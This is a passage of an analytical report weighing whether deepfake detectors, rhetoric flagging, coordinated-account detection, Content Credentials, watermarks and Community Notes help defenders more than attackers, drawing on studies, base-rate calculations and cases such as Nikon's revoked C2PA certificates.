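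Those were freely available research detectors that nobody had retrained for the test. Commercial services typically did best in *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026), which compared 36 detectors on 100 pictures chosen to be difficult. General-purpose AI models that can read images came next, ahead of most open-source detectors.

BitMind, a company that makes a detector, keeps it current through an open competition in which some participants make fakes and others try to catch them. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports the company's tests of its own product. On deepfakes that circulated in 2024, the detector had an AUC of 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, compared with 0.56 and 0.63 for the best open-source detectors. On images from generators that were new to the oldest version, successive retrained versions raised the AUC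 from 0.842 to 0.902. But the company also reports an unflattering result, which it had little reason to invent. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of genuine videos, the detector caught just 24% of the fake ones.

Detectors perform worse in real use than in laboratory tests, partly because of the tests themselves. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) points to evidence that detectors often learn the quirks of a particular test collection, which raises their scores without making them better at spotting forgeries.

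People are not an obvious alternative to detection tools. According to *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), many studies have found that untrained viewers do little better than chance at recognizing high-quality fake faces. Video seems easier to judge. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) judged 76% of clips correctly, but they mistook 108 of 390 deepfakes for real videos and were as confident about the fakes as about the genuine videos.

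There is much less evidence on rhetoric flagging. Forethought's sketch gives no accuracy figures. If each of the five steps above were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all five would be right about 77% of the time. Some faults are also easier to establish than others. Two people who read the bus-lane study can agree that it proves nothing about bus lanes, but they may never agree on whether "killing" is manipulative or just vivid. A tool that only compares a claim with its cited source, which Forethought calls a cite-checker, should therefore be more dependable than a general one.

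For coordinated accounts, OpenAI's report describes the groups it caught but gives no error rates. Some operations also lack the usual signs. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a Russian front organization that recruited researchers in Latin America who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. Much of what the organization published was their own research. Because the researchers were real people, software that looks for fake ones could miss the operation.

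### The base-rate problem

Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both manipulative and honest posts. None of the commercial detectors in the 2024 test that Miyachi and Uys cite reached even 90%. A platform runs this detector on a million posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are manipulative. It catches 9,500 of them and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 honest posts, or 49,500. Of the 59,000 flags, only about 16% are correct.

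Honest posts outnumber manipulative ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest posts produces more flags than a high detection rate on manipulative ones. BitMind's strict setting for video does hardly better. Among a million videos, 1% of them fake, it would catch 2,400 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 real videos, so about 20% of its flags would be right. The detector in the example would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half its flags to be right while still catching 95% of manipulation.

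Test scores can hide this problem. Of the 100 pictures that Deshmukh and colleagues used, 79 were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would be 79% accurate on them but only 1% accurate on the platform above.

These errors mostly harm people who write honest posts. They may get a warning label, lose readers or have to appeal, while the platform loses little unless it has to answer the appeals. Readers are also harmed, because they learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. A false flag on a genuine video of wrongdoing is worse, because it helps liars dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. Anyone behind the 500 missed posts gains if readers assume that posts without a warning have passed a check.

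The same software's flags are correct far more often where manipulation is common. Suppose a fact-checker has 1,000 posts that readers have reported, 300 of them manipulative. If the detector catches 285 of those and wrongly flags 35 others, 89% of its flags are correct, and a person can check each flagged post before anything happens to its author. This is a strong argument for using detectors to sort a reviewer's queue rather than letting them act alone on every post.

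But people can also abuse a reporting system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who wrote status reports about campaigns against critics of the government. The user claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints about replies by Hui Bo, a dissident on X, to trigger X's automated enforcement. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. If such complaints work, attackers can use a platform's detection system against a critic without controlling it.

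### Revising until the warning disappears

Anyone who can query a detector can test drafts against it. With Forethought's writing mode, an honest writer of the bus-lane story might learn that the study doesn't support "proved" and change the line to "Takings fell 4% on one street during roadworks." A dishonest writer might change it to "Shopkeepers fear the worst as bus lanes arrive", which could avoid being highlighted and still leave readers with much the same impression as the original line.

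Testing drafts against a manipulation detector costs little. At the lowest price in Forethought's estimate, checking a page costs about 3 cents, so a writer could test 50 one-page drafts for under $2. With the most expensive models, the same test might cost a few hundred dollars, which a political campaign could easily afford.

Experiments suggest that even low-effort changes to an image can make detectors less reliable. Miyachi and Uys found that their detector's AUC fell from 0.936 on original images to 0.799 after one routine alteration, though another alteration made fakes easier to catch. They add that simple changes make several open-source detectors perform worse than chance. Deshmukh and colleagues point to studies in which deliberate attacks defeated detectors that did well on unaltered images.

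A defender of detectors could reply that evasion takes effort, and that a message may have to become less manipulative to pass. The second point holds when the detector flags what causes the harm. If a cite-checker flags a false claim about a study, the writer can pass only by dropping the claim or finding a source that supports it, and readers benefit either way. If the original story would have misled 1,000 people and the version that passes misleads 400, the detector has prevented 60% of the harm without showing readers a warning.

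Editing content to evade a detector doesn't make it less manipulative if the detector relies on a by-product of the manipulation. For example, removing the pixel traces that a detector looks for in a fake video leaves the lie as convincing as before. Removing loaded language has mixed effects. Calmer wording may persuade fewer people, but an insinuation in neutral prose can be more persuasive than an angry one because it looks like reporting.

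Detection can push operators to make their fake accounts more convincing. In the June 2026 case, the operators had studied Facebook's enforcement and planned to give their accounts believable everyday lives so that the accounts would last. This takes time, which limits how many accounts a team can run, but the accounts that survive deceive people better.

Some evidence suggests that the effort is a real burden. The user who reported on the Chinese campaigns described hundreds of staff, and said that platforms removed almost 200 of one operation's accounts within days. Of more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. Detection may explain only part of this low engagement. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that post something matters more than whether AI wrote it, and new fake accounts start with no followers.

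Operators can limit feedback by restricting how often anyone may query a detector, or by answering only yes or no. But honest authors then get less help, and outside critics find it harder to learn whom the detector wrongly flags. BitMind's public service runs the same version that Miyachi and Uys evaluated, so anyone can check their figures, but forgers can also test their work on it. Frequent retraining is a better defense because a draft that passes today may fail next month, though it does nothing about lies that people have already read.

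### From detection to surveillance

Individuals seem to use AI mostly to protect themselves. OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times more often than to create them, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. However, the count leaves out scams that criminals made with other companies' models, and one scam message can reach thousands of people.

Governments and their contractors can also use detection to monitor political speech. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025), which describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, whose users were writing sales pitches and fixing code for a tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to the pitches, the tool searched posts and comments on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend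 human-rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the authorities. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI could not verify any of those claims, and sellers tend to exaggerate. It did see the code, which most often referred to a small model from Meta that anyone can download and run on their own computer. When OpenAI banned the accounts, the users lost its help with paperwork and debugging, but the tool may have kept working.

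Users continued to make similar requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, supposedly for a government client. In the June 2026 case, someone asked ChatGPT to design a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but none about collecting it.

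Democracies buy such tools too. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has looked for contractors to monitor social media, citing growing threats to its staff, according to contract documents that The Intercept reviewed. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, December 2026) describes an investigation by the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, which found that the agency wanted daily reports on "negative references to ICE". *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the contractors' profiles can include people's locations and deleted messages. The agency already owned a tool that analyzes the sentiment of a person's posts and adds accounts to a watch list, according to *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (Immigration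 Policy Tracking Project, 2026).

Protecting officers from attack is a defensive purpose, and some of the threats are surely real, but real threats are so rare that the tool would mostly flag critics. Suppose 1 in 10,000 posts about an agency is a genuine threat, and the detector is again right 95% of the time. Among a million posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 49,995 other posts. Roughly 1 flag in 500 would be correct, and each of the rest could put someone who had merely complained into a file.

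Poor accuracy hurts protection more than it hurts surveillance. A platform that wrongly labels its users' posts loses their trust, and readers stop heeding the labels. An agency that keeps files on people to discourage criticism loses almost nothing when it makes a mistake, because the person in the file may never find out, and knowing that the files exist may be enough to keep others quiet.

### Which way each detector leans

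The table applies the five tests from the start of this report.

| Test | Rhetoric flagging | Synthetic-media detection | Detection of coordinated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit survive rivals having it? | Yes. Everyone who uses it is harder to mislead | Yes, as far as it works | For platforms, yes. For critics under watch, owning a copy is no defense |
| Does it work when code and data are public? | Citation checks do. Lists of suspect phrases don't | Badly, because forgers can practice on a copy | Badly, because operators can avoid known signals |
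| Can those affected see it and switch it off? | Yes in a reader's own browser, no when a platform labels posts | Viewers can ignore the result, but the person who posted the picture can't | No |
| Does it give attackers useful feedback? | A great deal in writing mode | A great deal if anyone can submit files | Little, mostly through suspensions |
| How much harm follows capture? | Small for a browser add-on, large for a default label | Genuine evidence loses credibility | Severe, because the owner gets a map of who is connected to whom |

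Rhetoric flagging tends to help protection more than attack when readers run it themselves, most clearly when it only compares claims with their sources. A writing mode, which lets people check their own drafts, weakens this advantage but doesn't reverse it, because a liar usually has to give up some of the deception to satisfy a citation checker. The main reason for caution is the lack of accuracy figures.

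Synthetic-media detection also leans toward protection, because having a detector doesn't give anyone much power over others, but the protection is currently weak. Detectors miss too many fakes and wrongly flag too many real photos to justify automatic labels on the open web. A detector's score is useful in a newsroom, where someone already has a reason to doubt a particular clip and will check it further.

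Detection of coordinated accounts helps platforms remove networks of fake people, but it leans toward strategic use. It is the only one of these tools whose operator must watch large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. The adoption test misses the problem, because ordinary users cannot cancel a government's advantage by getting the software themselves. Outsiders can distinguish the two uses by what the operator searches for. Defensive use looks for coordinated behavior, such as two hundred accounts that opened on the same day and post in unison, which is suspicious whatever their opinions. The tools in OpenAI's surveillance cases selected people by subject, such as human-rights protests or religion, and would have flagged an honest person posting alone under her own name.

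## Does provenance checking favor honest publishers?

Detectors search a file for traces that its maker would rather hide, while provenance tools rely on makers who want to be recognized. A camera or a newspaper attaches evidence of where a picture came from, and a reader's software checks it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, develops the main standard, Content Credentials.

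### How Content Credentials work

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded street.

1. The camera saves the picture and computes a hash, a short code derived from the whole file. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same one.
2. The camera writes a manifest, which is a set of statements about the picture. C2PA (2025) requires at least two of them: a list of actions, such as "created", and the hash that ties the manifest to the file.
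3. The camera signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A certificate connects the public key to a signer, such as the camera's maker.
4. The photographer crops the picture in editing software that supports the standard. The software checks the camera's manifest, then writes and signs a new one that lists the original picture and the crop. The cropped file usually doesn't include the original, so later viewers rely on the software's note that the original passed.
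5. The newspaper may add its own signature when it publishes the picture.
6. A reader's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. If everything matches, it shows a badge.

If the photographer had used software that doesn't support the standard, the hash would no longer match and the check would fail. The newspaper could still sign the cropped version, but according to C2PA, it would then be vouching for the crop as well, even though the record doesn't mention it.

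A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file shows what its publisher claims. An actor can pose as a flood victim, and a newspaper can run a real picture from 2019 under a headline about yesterday. An optional timestamp from a trusted service would expose the old picture by showing that the file existed in 2019, but it wouldn't reveal that the victim was an actor.

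### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content itself. With SynthID, Google's watermark, one neural network makes tiny changes to an image's pixels in a pattern people can't see, and another looks for the pattern. For text, SynthID influences which words the model picks.

In a simplified version of text watermarking, the model draws two candidates for the next word from its usual probabilities. A secret key and the preceding few words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The model keeps the candidate with the higher score. Since both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time, about three-quarters of the words in watermarked text score 1, compared with half in ordinary text. In a 200-word passage, about 150 words would score 1 instead of 100, and chance alone would rarely push ordinary text above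 120.

If someone rewrites half the words, the expected count falls to 125, which is still suspicious. If they rewrite everything, it falls to 100 and the watermark is gone. The signal is also weak where the model has little choice. After "The capital of France is", both candidates will almost always be "Paris".

### Removal and forgery

Anyone can remove a Content Credential by taking a screenshot. Social networks often discard the record when they compress uploads, so honest publishers can lose it without anyone attacking them. Removing an image watermark takes more work, but it can be done by adding noise and having another image generator redraw the picture. People who make fakes with a generator that adds no watermark can skip that step.

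Forging a signature is hard because the forger has to steal a private key or trick a device that holds one. Signatures therefore protect a newspaper against impersonation, since a forger can easily copy its logo but not its signature. They don't expose an anonymous account that posts unsigned fakes, because an unsigned file has no signature to check.

A watermark is good evidence that an AI system processed a file, but it does little to show that the event in the file never happened. Forging a watermark can be easy, even without the secret key. Suppose a bystander films a police beating and publishes a still from the video. Someone who wants to discredit the still could ask an AI editor that watermarks everything it produces to brighten one corner. The result would look almost identical and carry a real watermark, and the police could invite reporters to run the detector themselves. The bystander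 could answer by producing the original, but only if it still exists and people see it.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon first added Content Credentials to a camera on August 27, 2025, in an update for its Z6III. It aimed the service mainly at media organizations and at creators who need a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way around it.

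The Nikon Z6III can blend two exposures into one picture, and the first can be a file already on the memory card. Horshack took a picture with a camera that had no credentials and moved the card to a Z6III that had them. He then left the lens cap on for the second exposure and chose the mode that keeps the lighter of each pair of pixels. Because the second frame was black, the result was a copy of the first picture with the Z6III's signature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the copy passed an online checking tool run by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard.

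Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. New users could no longer get certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's cloud. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format and used the same trick to get a valid signature on an exact digital copy.

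About two weeks after the suspension, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost the proof attached to their pictures, as Horshack did. The forgeries still passed, because revoking a certificate only works if the software checks whether the certificate is still valid, and the available tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his pictures failed. He asked the developers of one open-source tool to make it the default, and heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites were still accepting the forged images.

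Nikon has been slow to recover. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) described the service as still disabled. In October, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) listed no repair among the update's changes.

The camera signed a false record because its designers had overlooked a way for outside pictures to get in, not because anyone broke the cryptography or stole a key. The claim that signatures are hard to forge is therefore about the cryptography, and the device around it can be much weaker. C2PA now runs a program that checks products against security requirements and records each product's security level in its certificate. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* guards against a simpler trick, photographing a screen, by verifying that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers still pictures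 but not video.

### Tracing a claim to its source

A signature on a news article shows who published it, but not whether its claims are true. To check them, Forethought proposes software that would split a document into individual claims, mark each as new or borrowed and as fact or opinion, and follow the citations back to their sources. Where a citation is missing, the software would estimate the likely source. It would then score the sources at each level of the citation chain, lowering the score for conflicts of interest and for groups of authors who cite one another in circles.

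In an invented example, twelve articles report that 40% of nurses plan to quit. Nine of them cite the other three, and those three cite a press release from a staffing agency that surveyed 60 of its own clients. A reader who counted articles would see twelve sources, but tracing the citations would show that all twelve rely on one agency with a financial interest in the answer.

Unlike signing, tracing doesn't need the speaker's cooperation. A liar can leave a picture unsigned and lose nothing, but a missing citation is visible. It isn't proof of lying, though, because a reporter protecting an informant would also omit the source, just like one who invented the quote. Propagandists could also create a source to cite by publishing an official-looking report and having several websites cite it. Whether the scores would catch this is unknown, since Forethought gives a design but no test results.

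### Calling real evidence fake

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some people read about it and others watched the video. Some then saw no reply from the politician, while others saw a reply, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other attacked political opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

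Among people who had read about the scandal, both versions of the claim of fakery raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the standards of the field. In the first experiment, 44% of readers who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a claim of fakery. The claims were less effective against video. Neither version raised support among viewers in the first experiment, and in a repeat almost two years later only the attack on opponents did, by 0.14 standard deviations.

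Claiming fakery also earned politicians more support than apologizing. The claim didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal, so some participants may have rewarded a politician for fighting back. In a further experiment, the researchers found that a fact-check could wipe out the gain.

The video result may no longer hold. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the first experiment and its repeat, and AI video has improved a great deal since 2022.

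Schiff and colleagues didn't test signatures, but their results suggest where signing would help. Politicians gained the most from falsely calling a story fake when it was a written report. Signatures are least useful there, because a politician who calls a story false isn't disputing that the newspaper published it. For video, a camera's signature is direct evidence against the claim that software made the footage, provided that the person filming had such a camera and the signature survived. If not, a lying politician can now argue that genuine footage would have a signature.

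The strength of that argument depends on how many people sign. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of an event, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and no fake ever gets a valid signature.

| Genuine pictures with a signature | Genuine pictures without one | Fakes without one | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

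When only 5% of genuine pictures are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a picture is fake, so a liar who dismisses a genuine picture because it is unsigned has a weak argument. At 95% the argument is fairly strong, which badly hurts the people who took the remaining 5%. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned media less, but it answers "Maybe" to whether people should distrust such media. Widespread signing would create the two tiers whatever C2PA intended. Signing therefore reduces the liar's dividend for signed evidence and may increase it for unsigned evidence.

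### Witnesses who need to stay anonymous

Some people have good reasons not to sign their footage. Human-rights groups such as WITNESS, which helps people film abuses, worry that a record meant to show where footage came from could also lead the police to whoever filmed it. The recorded time, place and camera may be enough to identify a journalist or protester.

C2PA's main reply is that its core standard doesn't require anyone's name. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* defines a separate signed statement that a person or organization can add if they want credit. C2PA also allows redaction. In its example, someone films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human-rights organization, which checks the record and removes the details about the person who filmed it. The footage still has a verifiable record that could help a court accept it, and the person has to trust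 only the organization with those details, not the court or the public.

These protections depend on the companies that build the software. An older version of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification stated that creators and publishers "always have control" over whether to include provenance data. In a later version, the companies are only "strongly encouraged" to offer control over certain data. The World Privacy Forum also reports that some users of the standard want creators' identities always attached, to protect their rights. A file with no name in it may still be traceable. Nikon put certificates on the cameras of registered users, so a manufacturer could hold records that connect a signature to an account.

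One safeguard for publishers could harm witnesses. Because files easily lose their provenance records, C2PA allows an invisible watermark that lets software find a copy of the record in online storage. This would restore a newspaper's credit after a social network had removed the record. It would also restore a record that a protester had deleted on purpose, if a copy were online.

### What the law requires

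In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and national authorities can enforce it (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output so that software can recognize it, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose them. Systems on the market before August had until December 2 to comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the marking duty had taken effect for text, images, audio and video, so it now covers both old and new systems.

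Companies that break the labelling rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, notes that companies don't have to label older content. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out ways to comply.

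Publishers must disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies can rely on their existing review procedures to qualify for this exception. Readers therefore can't conclude that a person wrote a news article just because it has no label.

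California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, set the same starting date of August 2, 2026. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that recognizes the provider's own output. The Act doesn't cover text. From January 2027, the amendments also require large platforms to show users provenance data and not knowingly strip it. Makers of new cameras must offer signing from 2028. The platform duty could do more for honest publishers than the rest of the Act, because readers can't check a signature that disappears on upload.

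Both laws bind companies that a regulator can identify and fine, but a propagandist can run a freely available model at home and leave its output unmarked. If all law-abiding companies mark their output, that might even help him, because readers may trust an unmarked picture just as they may trust a post that a detector missed.

### Whom the tools recognize

On the five tests, the three kinds of provenance tool differ most in what an attacker can learn from them and how much damage results if someone captures them.

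| Test | Content Credentials | Watermarks | Claim tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit survive rivals having it? | Yes. One publisher's signature takes nothing from another's | Yes. Every reader can benefit from the same mark | Mostly. A rival can also use it to hunt for weak sources |
| Does it work when code and data are public? | Yes, while private keys stay secret | The method can be public, but the key can't | Yes. Anyone can recheck a citation |
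| Can those affected see it and switch it off? | Signers usually can, if their software allows it. People in the picture can't | Usually not | Readers can ignore it, but authors can't opt out |
| Does it give attackers useful feedback? | Little. A failed check doesn't help anyone forge a signature | A good deal, if anyone can query the detector | Some. A propagandist can see which invented sources score well |
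| How much harm follows capture? | Whoever controls the trust list can shut publishers out | Whoever holds the key can make genuine material look AI-made | A false rating for one source spreads to every claim that rests on it |

Content Credentials give the strongest evidence of where content came from, but they favor publishers readers already know, and some of those are dishonest. A state propaganda channel can sign every broadcast, and its signatures will be valid if an authority on the trust list issues it a certificate. An honest blogger can sign too, because the standard is open and royalty-free, but C2PA concedes that viewers may find nothing useful about a signer they have never heard of. Signing puts some pressure on dishonest publishers over time. A channel that signed a false story can't later claim that someone else made it, so the story can count against the channel in a reliability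 tracker.

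## How does Community Notes work, and whom does it protect?

Community Notes lets volunteers correct anything in a post on X, including a false caption on a signed picture, without the poster's cooperation. Other volunteers rate the corrections, and X publishes both the ratings and the code that uses them to decide whether a note appears. Twitter, as X was then called, started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and notes have appeared directly under posts since late 2022. Every reader of a post sees the same note, so it gives no reader an advantage over another.

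### From proposal to display

Suppose someone posts a photo of a flooded airport and claims it shows Miami this morning. A contributor, a user enrolled in the program, recognizes the photo and proposes a note of up to 280 characters, explaining that the picture was taken in another city in 2017 and linking to the original news story. At first, only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can select reasons such as weak sources or biased wording.

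A note has the status Needs More Ratings until its ratings clearly favor Helpful or Not Helpful. In practice the software needs about five ratings to mark a note Not Helpful and about ten to mark it Helpful, at which point X shows it to everyone. The status can still change as contributors keep rating. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, or 10%, and 30% of those later disappeared when their status changed.

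### The bridging algorithm

X chooses notes by looking for support from people who usually disagree, because a simple vote count would let whichever political side had more contributors choose the notes. It does this with matrix factorization, a method that became famous for predicting which films people would like. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on the system at X, set out the formula in *Gaming Consensus*.

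predicted rating = global average + rater leniency + note score + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The global average reflects how readily contributors as a whole rate notes helpful, and a rater's leniency is how far they depart from that average. The software represents each rater's viewpoint as a number, mostly between −0.5 and 0.5. It infers this number from past ratings, not from a declared party, so two people who keep approving the same notes get similar numbers. On X, negative numbers roughly correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right.

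The software searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. If a note's support comes mostly from one side, the viewpoint term can account for that support, which keeps the note score low. X shows notes that score above about 0.40.

In this example with two invented notes, the global average and every rater's leniency are both 0.17. Raters on one half of the political spectrum are at −0.5, and those on the other half are at +0.5. The calculation leaves out a penalty that the real system applies to large values.

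| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters at −0.5 who call it helpful | 90 out of 90 | 80% |
| Raters at +0.5 who call it helpful | 0 out of 10 | 80% |
| Overall approval | 90% | 80% |
| Predicted rating at viewpoint 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Note score, after subtracting 0.17 + 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Does X show it? | No | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 1 at viewpoint −0.5 and 0 at +0.5. A straight line through those two points has a value of 0.5 at viewpoint zero, and subtracting 0.34 leaves a score of 0.16. The slope of the line, −1, is the note's own viewpoint. Another 900 supporters at −0.5 would change nothing, because the average there is already 1. Note B's line is flat at 0.8, so its score is 0.46.

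With these numbers, the average of the two sides' approval rates has to exceed 74%. There is also a second condition, which Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe: the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, this means that the two sides' approval rates must differ by less than 50 points. A note that everyone on one side likes therefore still needs just over half of the other side. (A group whose members pretend to disagree can try to fake this kind of support, which the next section takes up.)

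The penalty matters for notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that it pulls every score toward zero with the same force however many people have rated the note, while each new rating adds to the pull the other way. Suppose the penalty has the same effect as two extra ratings that imply a score of zero. Note B would then score 0.38 after ten ratings and 0.45 after a hundred. X would show it only in the second case, although 80% of each side approved of it both times.

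### What a note changes

X's published recommendation code doesn't rank noted posts lower in people's feeds, so any drop in sharing comes from how people react to the note. Researchers can't assign notes at random, so two teams compared posts that got a visible note with similar posts where contributors had proposed one but X never showed it.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. The study compared each noted post with a weighted average of other posts whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed nearly the same course until the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, the noted posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views.

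Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, studied 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that received a note with a post that didn't, by a similar author on a similar subject, and compared how the number of reposts changed in each. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2% on average, starting at 36% in the first hour and reaching 67% in the twelfth. For the four months that both teams covered, their monthly estimates run from 46% to 55%, close to the first team's figure. Because the two teams used different methods, this agreement is good evidence that the effect is real. The 61.2% average is probably higher because it includes later months, when notes had become more effective as the program matured.

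These percentages count only what happens after the note appears. Over a post's whole life, notes reduced reposts by less, 11.6% in the first study and 14.9% in the second, because most people who were going to share the post had already done so. Half of a post's reposts in its first 36 hours came within about six hours, while the median note took 18 hours to appear. The results from Slaughter and colleagues show how much it matters that notes appear quickly.

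| Time from post to visible note | Fewer reposts after the note | Fewer reposts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The posts that took longest to get a note gained 13.6% more views after the note than they otherwise would have, so a very late note may remind people of a post they would have forgotten. Chuai and colleagues calculate that adding a note to every misleading post two hours after it appeared would have cut total reposts by 52.3%.

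Some authors delete a post after it is corrected. To measure this, the same team compared posts whose notes scored just above 0.40 with posts whose notes scored just below it. The notes were almost equally good, but readers saw only those above 0.40, and the odds that the author deleted the post were 94.3% higher for that group. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found that corrected accounts got fewer replies to their posts in the following week, but did not seem to post more carefully.

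Notes also seem to earn more trust than plain warning labels. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, showed 36 posts, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans. Participants saw either no fact-check, a flag from experts, a flag from the community, or a real note with its explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.63 for notes, 0.59 for expert flags and 0.57 for community flags. Since the community flag did slightly worse than the expert flag, the gain came from the explanation rather than the crowd. The experiment didn't test explanations by experts, so it can't show whether the crowd's explanations would earn more trust.

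### Which readers benefit

Community Notes appear to reduce sharing about equally among left- and right-leaning users. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a note cut reposts by 62.5% in the first group and 62.6% in the second. People who had often encountered misinformation before responded about as strongly as those who had not. Previous contact with the author mattered more, with reposts falling by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and 58.6% among those who had. Notes were also less effective on posts by verified accounts and accounts with many followers, and on political and health posts.

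A politician's loyal audience therefore gets less protection than strangers who come across the politician's post. Drolsbach and colleagues found a similar pattern in trust. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.2 points out of 100 among Trump supporters when the misleading post was politically neutral, but by only 2.3 points when the post suited their politics. Among Biden supporters, trust rose by 6.4 points even when the post suited theirs.

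Readers may trust a misleading post more because it has no note, just as they may trust a post more when a detector misses it. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for this.

### Posts that never get a note

Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X rated 8.3% of the notes written by January 2025 as helpful, after an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite a study finding that, for 74% of misleading posts with accurate notes, X never showed the notes to users. The monthly share of notes rated helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025.

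Most of the remaining notes were undecided rather than rejected. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, which also run to January 2025, 4.0% of 1.85 million notes had the status Not Helpful and 88.1% were still waiting for a decision. Some of the waiting notes had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support that came almost entirely from one side. Wider participation would help the notes with too few ratings but might not help those with one-sided support.

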